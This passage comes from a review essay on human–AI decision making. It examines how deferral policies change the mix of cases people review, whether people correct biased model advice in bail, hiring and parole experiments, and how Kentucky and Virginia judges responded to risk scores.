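Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the gain in accuracy to people's greater confidence in their own ability. But the control group saw different images, and the system had chosen the delegated images because people were likely to get them right. Easier images would raise accuracy, confidence and satisfaction. A better comparison is between the two groups that saw delegated images, where knowing about the delegation made no significant difference to accuracy, confidence or satisfaction.

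The model alone would have been right on 60% of the delegated images, and the combined system beat both the model and the unaided people. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues also found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that joint performance improved when an AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI.

Telling clinicians that a model has deferred to them can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the model's prediction for a condition was likely to mislead, some clinicians saw only the message that the model "defers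 to you".

Clinicians working without the model failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. This rose to 42% on the conditions the model deferred, while unnecessary treatment hardly changed, at 40% and 41%. Some clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had first confirmed in writing that it didn't mean this. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference formally.

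The hand-off was only partial, because the model's predictions about the patient's other conditions stayed on the screen. A clinician who sees "pneumonia: likely" next to a blank for heart failure may well stop looking for heart failure. The same could happen to a moderator whose filter flags a post for spam but defers on hate speech.

### What ends up in the deferred pile

None of these researchers varied the mix of cases that people received. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues did so in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), after checking what mix deferral methods produce. They tested deferral based on the model's confidence alone, deferral that compares the model's confidence with a prediction of whether a human would be right, and joint training of the classifier and the deferral rule.

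The first dataset consisted of chest X-rays, and only 3.2% of the training images showed a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. Pneumothorax cases were therefore heavily overrepresented among the deferred images, but if they were as rare in the test images as in training, 84% to 88% of the deferred images would still show no pneumothorax.

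The researchers got more extreme deferred piles when they removed training examples of the most common class from three other datasets. One was the Davidson dataset of tweets, where the most common label is "offensive". The table shows how the share of "offensive" tweets in the deferred pile grew as their share of the training data shrank, with 10% of cases deferred throughout.

| Most common class in | Model's confidence | Model and human compared | Trained together |
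| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galaxy photographs | 53% to 91% | 46% to 67% | 51% to 90% |
| Tweets | 47% to 92% | 50% to 90% | 47% to 93% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 7% to 27% | 7% to 33% | 6% to 30% |

A moderator working with the most altered tweet models would therefore have had a queue in which about nine in ten tweets carried the same label. A queue becomes this uneven only if the model was trained on few examples of something common in use. That could happen when a platform launches a filter in a new country, for instance, but it shouldn't happen when a filter's training data match the posts it handles.

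### The galaxy experiment

To find out whether a lopsided set of cases affects people's judgement, Pesenti and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who left the experiment's browser tab at most once. Each person classified 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth, where a non-smooth galaxy has visible features such as spiral arms. A model had deferred all the photographs, and the participants knew this. They got no feedback on their answers.

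The researchers randomly assigned each person to a set of photographs that was half smooth and half non-smooth, 90% smooth, or 90% non-smooth. All three sets drew on the same pool of photographs, so differences in difficulty can't easily explain the results. The researchers compared people's answers with the majority answer of about 30 earlier volunteers per photograph. The figures marked "about" follow from the overall averages.

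| Pile | Right on smooth galaxies | Right on non-smooth galaxies | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 64% | 66% |

People were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their pile. After allowing for differences between people and between photographs, the odds of classifying a smooth galaxy correctly were 2.2 times as high with the balanced pile as with the mostly smooth one. For non-smooth galaxies, the odds were 1.9 times as high with the balanced pile as with the mostly non-smooth one. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

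People who received mostly one class also did better on the rare class, although the improvement was not statistically significant for smooth galaxies. Average accuracy with the two classes weighted equally therefore hardly changed. But nine in ten photographs belonged to the common class, which these people got wrong more often, so overall accuracy fell by about 10 points.

### Why people misjudged the common class

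Psychologists would probably have predicted the opposite, because of the prevalence effect. This is the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare, as when an airport screener who almost never sees a weapon overlooks one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search and found that people become much more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, though no worse at telling targets from everything else. That reluctance would have lowered accuracy on the rare class in the galaxy experiment.

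Pesenti and colleagues instead favour the test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "B" four times in a row often doubt themselves and choose something else, because they expect the right answers to vary. Someone who has just called ten galaxies smooth might likewise feel a non-smooth one is due.

People given the mostly smooth pile answered "smooth" about 57% of the time, although the correct share was 90%. If they had judged each photograph as the balanced group did, they would have answered "smooth" about 67% of the time. They apparently shifted their answers towards an even split.

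The researchers' own evidence for the test-taker's effect is weaker. They found that when people switched answers after a longer run of identical ones, the new answer was less often right with the lopsided piles, but not with the balanced one. However, this could happen even if people ignored their previous answers. With the mostly smooth pile, an answer of "smooth" was right about 98% of the time and an answer of "non-smooth" only about 20%. People said "smooth" more often, so longer runs were more likely to be runs of "smooth" and to end with a mistaken "non-smooth". With the balanced pile, both answers were right about three-quarters of the time, so the length of the run would make little difference. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and inconclusive.

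Another possible explanation is that people's idea of the rare class expanded. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that when blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. Similarly, people who rarely saw a non-smooth galaxy may have begun to count faint irregularities as features.

This kind of shift appears mainly when people don't learn whether they were right, as in the galaxy experiment. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes a large online study of skin lesions in which people became more reluctant to report a problem when problems were rare, but only if they got feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports similar results for novices and laboratory professionals looking for abnormal blood cells. With feedback,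 both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare, though the effect was smaller for the professionals. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

So the data clearly count against the prevalence effect, but they can't distinguish the test-taker's effect from an expanding concept. The difference matters for the remedy. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which should help people who expect an even split. But Levari and colleagues found that people's concepts expanded even when they knew this might happen and could earn money by resisting it. Telling reviewers the actual proportions may also cause the opposite error. According to Lyu and colleagues, people who know that a target is rare become reluctant to report it even without feedback, so a moderator told that 90% of the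 queue is harmless might start missing real abuse.

### From kinds of galaxy to groups of people

The galaxy experiment shows that a deferral policy can change how accurate people are. It does not show that such a policy makes them less fair, because it involved two classes of galaxy rather than social groups. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured group bias in human decisions on deferred cases, though one may exist. The closest was *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment that varied the sex and ethnicity of parole candidates. However, its AI-assisted participants saw a recommendation on every case.

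A queue with a lopsided mix of cases could produce group bias. Suppose a platform sends deferred posts in African American English (AAE) to moderators who know the dialect, and 90% of those posts are harmless, compared with half of the posts in the general queue. If both sets of moderators reacted as the galaxy participants did, with harmless posts in place of smooth galaxies, they would wrongly remove 38% of the harmless AAE posts and 28% of the other harmless posts. This 10-point gap would arise even though the two sets of moderators were equally skilled and neither was prejudiced. The AAE moderators would also leave up a smaller share of rule-breaking posts, about 14% against 22%.

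If all the posts went into one queue, there might be no gap between the groups. A moderator who expected more violations than there were would probably be too harsh on everyone's harmless posts. The groups would fare differently only if the moderator had different expectations for each group, or if one group's harmless posts looked more like violations.

To show that this happens, researchers would first need to know what the queues contain. Pesenti and colleagues counted deferred tweets by label but not by dialect, and one group's harmless posts may not follow the overall pattern. A filter that misclassifies harmless AAE tweets with high confidence, as the classifier in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment may have done, would defer few of them, even if they were rare in training.

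Testing this would then require an experiment in which moderators judge the same posts in different queues, with the share of harmless posts varied separately for each group. The labels would have to come from people who know the dialect and have no part in the experiment. Some moderators should see the posts in an ordinary queue, without being told that a filter had deferred them, to separate the effect of deferral from any bias the moderators already had. Ideally, all the participants would be working moderators who get their usual feedback, since feedback seems to determine which way people err. Pesenti and colleagues calculated that they needed about 210 people to detect a small effect with two classes and no groups, and comparing groups would probably require considerably more.

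## Experiments in which people decide with a model's advice

Researchers can test directly whether people correct a model's bias by showing participants biased recommendations before they decide and counting how often they reject them. Researchers also need to know how people decide without the recommendations to tell what the advice changes.

### Predicting reoffending without advice

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid ran the best-known comparison between unaided people and a risk-scoring tool. They gave 400 Mechanical Turk workers short descriptions of real defendants from the COMPAS data and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Each worker judged 50 of the 1,000 defendants, so about 20 people judged each one. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that the workers' pooled answers were right 67% of the time.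 COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, which is statistically the same.

The workers didn't know the defendants' race. Even so, as an article in the AI Incident Database points out, they wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Dressel and Farid's paper gives these error rates:

| | Workers, pooled | COMPAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positives, Black defendants | 37% | 40% |
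| False positives, white defendants | 27% | 25% |
| False negatives, Black defendants | 29% | 31% |
| False negatives, white defendants | 40% | 48% |

Replacing COMPAS with these workers would have narrowed both gaps, but most of each gap would have remained.

The gaps don't prove that the workers were prejudiced. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out that if a prediction is equally reliable for two groups with different rearrest rates, the error rates must differ. Suppose that in both groups, police later rearrest 60% of the people a tool flags and 30% of those it doesn't. If the tool flags 60 of 100 people in group A, 52 people in that group avoid rearrest, of whom 24 (46%) were flagged. If it flags 30 of 100 in group B, 61 avoid rearrest, of whom 12 (20%) were flagged. The predictions are equally reliable for both groups, but people who avoid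 rearrest are more than twice as likely to have been flagged if they are in group A.

Holsinger and colleagues also thought the study had made the task too easy. The workers saw only facts known to predict reoffending, learned after each answer whether they were right, and earned a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. Pooling the answers of 20 workers also raised accuracy. The average worker was right only 62% of the time, and a defendant at a bail hearing usually faces a single judge.

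Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the study with 645 workers and varied these conditions. With the original data, workers were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, close to the 65% for COMPAS. The gap was wider for predictions of rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as if it had predicted no violent rearrests, while workers were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. The workers without feedback overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the 11% figure.

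More information didn't help the workers much either. In one dataset, Lin and colleagues added details such as employment and drug use. Among workers who got no feedback, the half of people they rated riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The half that an existing scoring tool rated riskiest included 74%. Real judges have plenty of information but rarely learn how their predictions turned out, so their situation is closer to the one in which the workers did badly.

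### Risk scores and the defendant's race

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether giving people a model's estimate improves their predictions equally for Black and white defendants. They trained a risk model on records of defendants whom US courts had released before trial, so they knew who had later missed a court date or been arrested again. The model used age, type of offence and criminal record, but not race or gender.

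The researchers then recruited 554 Mechanical Turk workers, who each estimated the risk for 25 real defendants in steps of 10 percentage points. Workers earned more for accurate estimates. All saw each defendant's race and gender, and a randomly chosen 304 also saw the model's estimate.

The advice lowered workers' false positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, compared with 10.1% for the model alone. It closed about 39% of the gap between unaided workers and the model, for both Black and white defendants. But workers with advice still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Unaided workers and the model also made more false positives for Black defendants.

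To see how much the advice moved people, Green and Chen calculated its influence on the estimates for each defendant:

influence = (average with advice − average without advice) ÷ (model's estimate − average without advice).

An influence of 0 means workers ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. The average was 0.61. When the model's estimate was lower than the unaided workers' average, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the estimate was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. If unaided workers would give a Black defendant and a white defendant the same 40% risk, and the model gave both 50%, these levels of influence would raise the workers' estimates to about 47% for the Black defendant and 45% for the white one.

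This is selective acceptance, in which people follow the same advice more readily for one group than for another. The effect here was small. When the model's estimate was the higher one, advice raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but reached it when the researchers analysed each estimate separately instead of averaging by defendant. It appeared only where the model's estimate was about 10 points above the unaided average. The often-quoted figure of "26% more influence" makes the effect sound much worse than a difference of about one percentage point in estimated risk.

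Workers also went above the model's estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of the time) than for white ones (22%), and below it less often (29% compared with 37%). Race did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen took account of the defendants' records. Workers tended to go higher for people with more arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted. Black defendants had longer records on average, so this double counting hurt them more, and it could do so even if no worker was hostile to them.

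The workers would have made poor overseers of the model. Those who were more confident in their own predictions did slightly worse, and workers' ratings of the model's accuracy and fairness were not significantly related to how accurate or fair it was on the defendants they saw. Workers did have a reasonable idea of how much the model influenced them. Only ten said they simply followed it, and on average they earned more for accuracy than those who described any other strategy.

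### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

Green and Chen's workers were amateurs, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions. Some of the recommendations they received came from a "generic" model that discriminated, and others from a model designed to be fair. The centre's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that the professionals were equally likely to follow recommendations from either model.

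This is evidence against the assumption that people correct a model's bias, because someone who corrects bias should reject discriminatory recommendations more often than fair ones. If a recruiter follows three-quarters of all recommendations regardless of their fairness, about three-quarters of the discriminatory ones will take effect.

Fair advice reduced gender bias in the final decisions but not nationality bias. The professionals' preferences affected their choices as much with a model's help as without it. However fair the model is, a manager who favours applicants of their own nationality can presumably still do so by choosing which recommendations to accept. The experiment doesn't show why this would preserve nationality bias more than gender bias.

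In interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A loan officer may therefore follow a recommendation they recognise as unfair because it looks profitable, and training them to spot bias would not change that decision. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. The Policy Lab recommends setting clear rules for overriding and giving decision makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

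### Résumés and racial preferences

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) varied which race a hiring model favoured and how strongly. Their 528 participants were ordinary Americans. In each round, they read a job description and five résumés, with four minutes to choose three people for interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified men, two white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose more candidates from one group than from the other. Names and memberships of clubs and associations signalled race.

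Participants first chose candidates without a model, and then with one that showed no racial preference, one that was moderately biased and one that was severely biased. The moderately biased model either matched three real language models' preferences for white candidates or reversed them. The severely biased model recommended every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

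| Model's recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No racial preference | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the model was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They followed a severely biased model slightly less closely, but still at least 85% of the time. People followed the model just as readily when it favoured non-white candidates, so prejudice against those candidates can't explain why they followed it.

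However, the experiment made it easy to follow the model. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so no choice among them was wrong, and participants got the same pay whatever they chose. Someone with no reason to prefer either pair might reasonably let the model break the tie. Participants also may not have been reading very closely, since they chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, which the researchers excluded. These results don't show that people would abandon a strong candidate on a model's advice. But an employer who breaks every tie in favour of white applicants is still discriminating, and such ties are common.

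Doubting the model didn't reliably protect people from its influence. Participants who called its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only about 4 percentage points when its severe bias fitted stereotypes, such as favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs, but by 49 points when the bias went against stereotypes. They may have recognised the first kind of discrimination but missed the second because it was unfamiliar. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests a weakness in human oversight, because a model can pick up odd preferences that no reviewer has learned to look for.

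The experiment also tested whether taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates could reduce bias. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status, and employers often use such tests in training about unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely than those who took it afterwards to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-paid ones.

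I would be cautious about buying such training on this evidence.

The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but no individual comparison was significant. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices. If the test helped, it probably did so by reminding people about stereotypes, and a simple warning might work as well.

### Two models with similar accuracy and different effects

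People don't follow every model equally. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed Mechanical Turk workers eight real biographies with names and job titles removed. Four described people in a given occupation, such as surgeon, and four described people in a similar one, such as physician. Each group of four had two women and two men. The workers had to pick the four people in the given occupation, so every choice had a right answer.

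Some workers chose alone, and others saw the picks of either a neural network or a simpler model that counts words and ignores their order. The screen looked the same for both models and gave no explanation. The table shows the gender gap, calculated as the percentage of qualified women selected minus the percentage of qualified men selected. Negative numbers favour men.

| | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher |
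| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers alone | 9 | −6 | 10 |
| Neural network alone | 11 | −7 | 3 |
| Workers with the neural network | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Word-count model alone | 23 | −16 | 4 |
| Workers with the word-count model | 15 | −16 | 7 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced the workers' bias and the word-count model added to it. The evidence for the neural network's effect is weak. Their results show significant gaps in the network's recommendations for three of the six occupations, although they describe it as unbiased. For paralegals, the workers and the network each favoured women, but oddly the combination hardly did. Each figure for the workers is based on 400 women and 400 men. The margin of error is therefore about 7 points, and the fall from 9 to 3 could be chance. Random recommendations, which favour neither sex, produced a gap of 13 points in favour of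 male surgeons.

The difference between the two models is more convincing, at 12 points for paralegals and 13 for surgeons. It also fits how often workers over-relied on each model, meaning they followed its advice even when it was wrong. They followed the word-count model's wrong picks 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network.

The researchers suggest that people trust a word-count model more because they find it easier to understand. But workers saw only the model's picks, so a likelier explanation may be that it picks biographies with the obvious words, which makes its mistakes look right at a glance. Workers with the word-count model were also more accurate than those with the neural network in all six occupations, so an employer who chose between the models on accuracy would have got more biased decisions.

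### Hiding group membership from the model

A common way to prevent biased advice is to keep race or gender out of the model, as Green and Chen did, but the person receiving the advice usually still knows the race or gender of the people being judged. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows mathematically that if this person is biased, a model without that information can leave the final decisions more unequal than a model with it.

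Suppose a reviewer estimates maths scores and believes that women average 55 and men 65, when both actually average 60. A gender-blind model reports an average of 60 for everyone. That fits what the reviewer already believed about people in general and contains no information about the difference between women and men, so the 10-point gap survives. If the model reports separate averages of 60 for women and 60 for men, the reviewer learns that the belief was wrong. In the researchers' simple example, the resulting gap is

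(1 − w) × gap the reviewer expects + w × gap in the model's data,

where w is the weight the reviewer gives the advice. The weight grows with the amount of data behind the advice and with the reviewer's own uncertainty. If w is 0.8, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2.

Under the same formula, separate averages would backfire if the reviewer expected no gap but the data contained one of 10 points, perhaps because of past discrimination. They would create a gap of 8 points where a gender-blind model would have created none. Whether to hide group membership therefore depends on whether the reviewer or the data is more biased, which an organisation may not know. Group-specific predictions can also raise the legal problem that Sargeant and colleagues describe for group-specific limits.

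Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to estimate test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, plus the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men overall, although women had done better on the test. When the average was specific to the test-taker's gender, the difference disappeared. The results were preliminary, and the cause was subtler than in the model. Participants misjudged how education and age relate to maths scores among women and men, but they didn't generally rate a woman below a man with the same profile.

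### Balanced advice and a chart of the model's bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* offers the most direct evidence that advice can make people fairer. In its experiment, 48 Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to candidates based on the COMPAS data. The participants included equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The researchers gave identical criminal histories to candidates of each race and sex, so participants had no statistical reason to treat the groups differently.

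Participants decided alone, with a model's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the model supposedly was and against whom. The order of these conditions varied. The charts were invented, and the recommendations contained the same mix of right and wrong advice for every group. The researchers calculated the absolute difference between each participant's results for Black and white candidates, then averaged these differences across participants.

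| Average gap between Black and white candidates | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 27 points | 17 points | 11 points |
| False positive rate | 40 points | 20 points | 17 points |
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* reports that the reductions between the first and last columns are statistically significant, as are most of those for sex. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, so if the charts really more than halved the racial gap in accuracy, parole boards would have good reason to use them.

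The last row of the table could explain the other two. A gap measured without regard to which group does better is almost never zero, even for a perfectly fair person, because luck alone will make their results better for one group, and luck matters more when there are fewer decisions. Someone with a 60% chance of being right about a candidate of either race would have an average accuracy gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 points over 16 and 14 points over 32. Those figures are very close to the reported ones. The false positive gap for people deciding alone is even less reliable, because it is based on two candidates of each race.

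The researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. Participants may have become fairer, but the same results would be expected if they had shown no racial bias in any of the three conditions. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would show which explanation is correct.

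The charts seem to have improved one other result, the share of parole refusals that were correct, which rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with the charts. The 45% is lower than expected, because half of the candidates had reoffended, and people who are right 60% of the time overall should normally be right about more than half of their refusals. It may partly reflect how the researchers scored participants who refused parole to few or none of the eight candidates. The charts also made the system significantly harder to use.

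### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in the advice explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. In most of them, people's decisions moved towards the model's. Wilson and colleagues' participants favoured white candidates when the model did, and non-white candidates when it favoured them. The Joint Research Centre's fair model reduced gender bias. The parole experiment used balanced recommendations, so following them would also have made people's decisions more equal. It didn't test whether people correct biased recommendations, even though its charts presented some as biased.

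The formula from Gillis and colleagues gives a rough idea of how strong this pull is. If people who would have a 10-point gap on their own give advice 60% of the weight, their final gap is 4 points when the advice has no gap and 22 points when it has a 30-point gap. The parole participants seem to have given their advice much less weight. They agreed with it 59% of the time, and would have agreed about half the time if they had ignored it completely. Following roughly one recommendation in six and ignoring the rest would produce the same result. Such a weak pull could hardly have halved the false positive gap, which is another reason to suspect the number of decisions.

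Whether the task had a right answer matters too. Wilson and colleagues' participants lost nothing by following the model, while Green and Chen's workers lost money if following it led to a mistake. The workers who saw risk scores still gave the model more weight than their own judgement, but they matched its estimate exactly only 41% of the time. Known answers also let researchers tell good advice from bad. Peng and colleagues could count how often people accepted a wrong pick, whereas the résumé experiment could only count who got an interview.

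Expertise probably explains less. The Joint Research Centre's participants were the only professionals in these advice experiments, and they were no more likely to reject discriminatory recommendations than fair ones. But interviews with them suggest that professionals are also motivated by loyalty to an employer, which amateurs lack and an experiment on Mechanical Turk can't reproduce.

The experiment also leaves out part of a judge's job. Green and Chen's workers predicted risk, but a judge deciding on bail must weigh risk against a defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that risk scores may make people pay more attention to reducing risk at the expense of other values. A score could then improve a judge's predictions and still lead to worse decisions. If scores are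 higher on average for Black defendants, a judge who starts to care more about risk will detain more Black defendants, even if the judge trusts the scores equally for everyone.

None of the lay participants' choices sent anyone to jail or deprived anyone of a job. A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice may be blamed if that person commits a crime, which could make judges follow high scores more closely than Green and Chen's workers did. Records of judges' decisions in real cases and a field experiment on loans are better evidence of how people treat advice when their decisions have real consequences.

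## Court records on judges who override risk scores

Kentucky has scored defendants for risk since 1976, and courts across the United States now use similar tools when they set bail or pass sentence. The judge almost always makes the final decision, and a wrong one can put someone in jail or lead to another crime. Court records show both the tool's advice and the judge's decision, which makes them a natural way to test whether people correct a tool's bias.

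### How a score reaches the judge

In Kentucky, a court employee called a pretrial officer interviews the defendant soon after arrest and scores the answers to a dozen questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the list that the state used from March 2011 to July 2013. Being charged with a new offence while another case is pending adds 7 points. A past misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and having no settled local address add 2 points each. A defendant with all four gets 13 points, the top of the "moderate" range. A past felony conviction would raise the total to 14, which counts as "high" risk.

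Within 24 hours of the booking, the officer presents the case to a judge, usually by phone, and gives the risk level but not the points. The judge decides in a few minutes, without seeing the defendant. The main question is whether to require money bail, which the defendant must post to get out of jail. In 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for a man facing drug, traffic and gun charges. He couldn't pay, and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

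Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges got only a risk score, which predicts what a defendant will do, with no recommendation on how to act on it. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. Judges who disagreed with a recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

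Judges largely ignore some risk tools. In Pennsylvania, if a defendant's risk is low or high, the sentencing judge sees a small text box that reads "Additional Information", which is a hint to order a background report. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's judges for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. Only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to talk, and those who did were probably more familiar with risk tools than most. The state's sentencing commission also found that the tool had not affected sentences. A tool with so little influence can hardly make judges' decisions fairer or less fair.

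### Kentucky: the same recommendation, different effects

Kentucky's 2011 law changed the advice judges received but not how defendants were scored. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who now came with a recommendation, and for high-risk defendants, who didn't. The recommendation increased the share of defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

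Before the law took effect, judges treated Black and white defendants with the same score about equally. Afterwards, white defendants at low or moderate risk were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black ones to avoid money bail, although the recommendation was the same for all of them.

If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Before the law it was about 1.4 points, so full compliance would also have widened it slightly. But about nine in ten defendants would have avoided money bail, up from about three in ten, and Black defendants would have been far better off than they were under the judges' actual decisions.

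Most of the racial difference in how often judges followed the recommendation arose because judges who saw many Black defendants followed it less often for everyone, not because individual judges trusted it less when the defendant was Black. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own overall response to the law, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

Suppose two judges each see 100 low-risk defendants, and both used to release 30% of such defendants without money bail.

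| | Rural judge | City judge | Both judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White defendants | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Black defendants | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Released without money bail after the law | 50% | 35% | 42.5% |
| White defendants released | 45 | 21 | 66 (44%) |
| Black defendants released | 5 | 14 | 19 (38%) |

The law creates a 6-point gap between Black and white defendants even though neither judge treats the two groups differently, so an audit of either judge would find nothing wrong.

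Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges political cover. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who followed the recommendation can blame the legislature. Kentucky elects its judges, and those in more racially mixed places may have expected less protection from following the recommendation. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural. Something else about city courts could explain the pattern.

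The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some hadn't done before. Albright accounted for this in a 2025 revision of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and estimated that the recommendation itself made leniency 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases, down from the original estimate of 50%. The study also covers only the last few months before the law, less than three in all. It records who had to post bail, not who would have missed court or committed a crime, so it can't show which of the judges' overrides were mistakes.

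### Virginia: mercy for the young

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. A low score came with a recommendation for diversion, meaning a sentence other than jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that defendants who scored just low enough for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it. But judges often overrode the tool, diverting only 44% of defendants with a recommendation and also diverting 16% of those without one.

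Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence. Among those whose scores were too high for a diversion recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white ones, a substantial difference given the average diversion rate of 16%. Among low-scoring defendants, race made no significant difference.

Across the state, the scores had no detectable effect on the racial gap in sentences, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Among the half of judges who responded most to the recommendation, Black defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to white defendants', and their sentences grew by about 17%. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because they received harsher sentences than white defendants with the same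 score. This analysis was exploratory, and the 4-point rise was only marginally significant.

In Virginia, Black defendants would probably not have done better if judges had followed every recommendation. In a simulation of full compliance, their chance of incarceration rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants'. But that increase disappeared under the assumption that judges would give a short jail term, instead of no jail, to low-risk defendants whose guideline sentence was prison. Judges' discretion may even have kept the racial gap from growing in Virginia, whereas in Kentucky it clearly left a wider gap than compliance would have.

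The clearest pattern was by age, with judges 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration relative to older defendants by 4 percentage points, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the scores fully.

Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so risk tools give it a lot of weight. Courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy, since young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old may know that the teenager could reoffend. A researcher who scores judges only on reoffending would record a prediction error, even though the judge was deciding whether the defendant's age justified mercy.

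There was no robust evidence that risk scores reduced reoffending, and judges used them less over time. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance with the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

When Virginia judges depart from the risk tool in bail decisions, they are usually harsher. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) examined 1,990 cases from Prince William County between 2016 and 2019.

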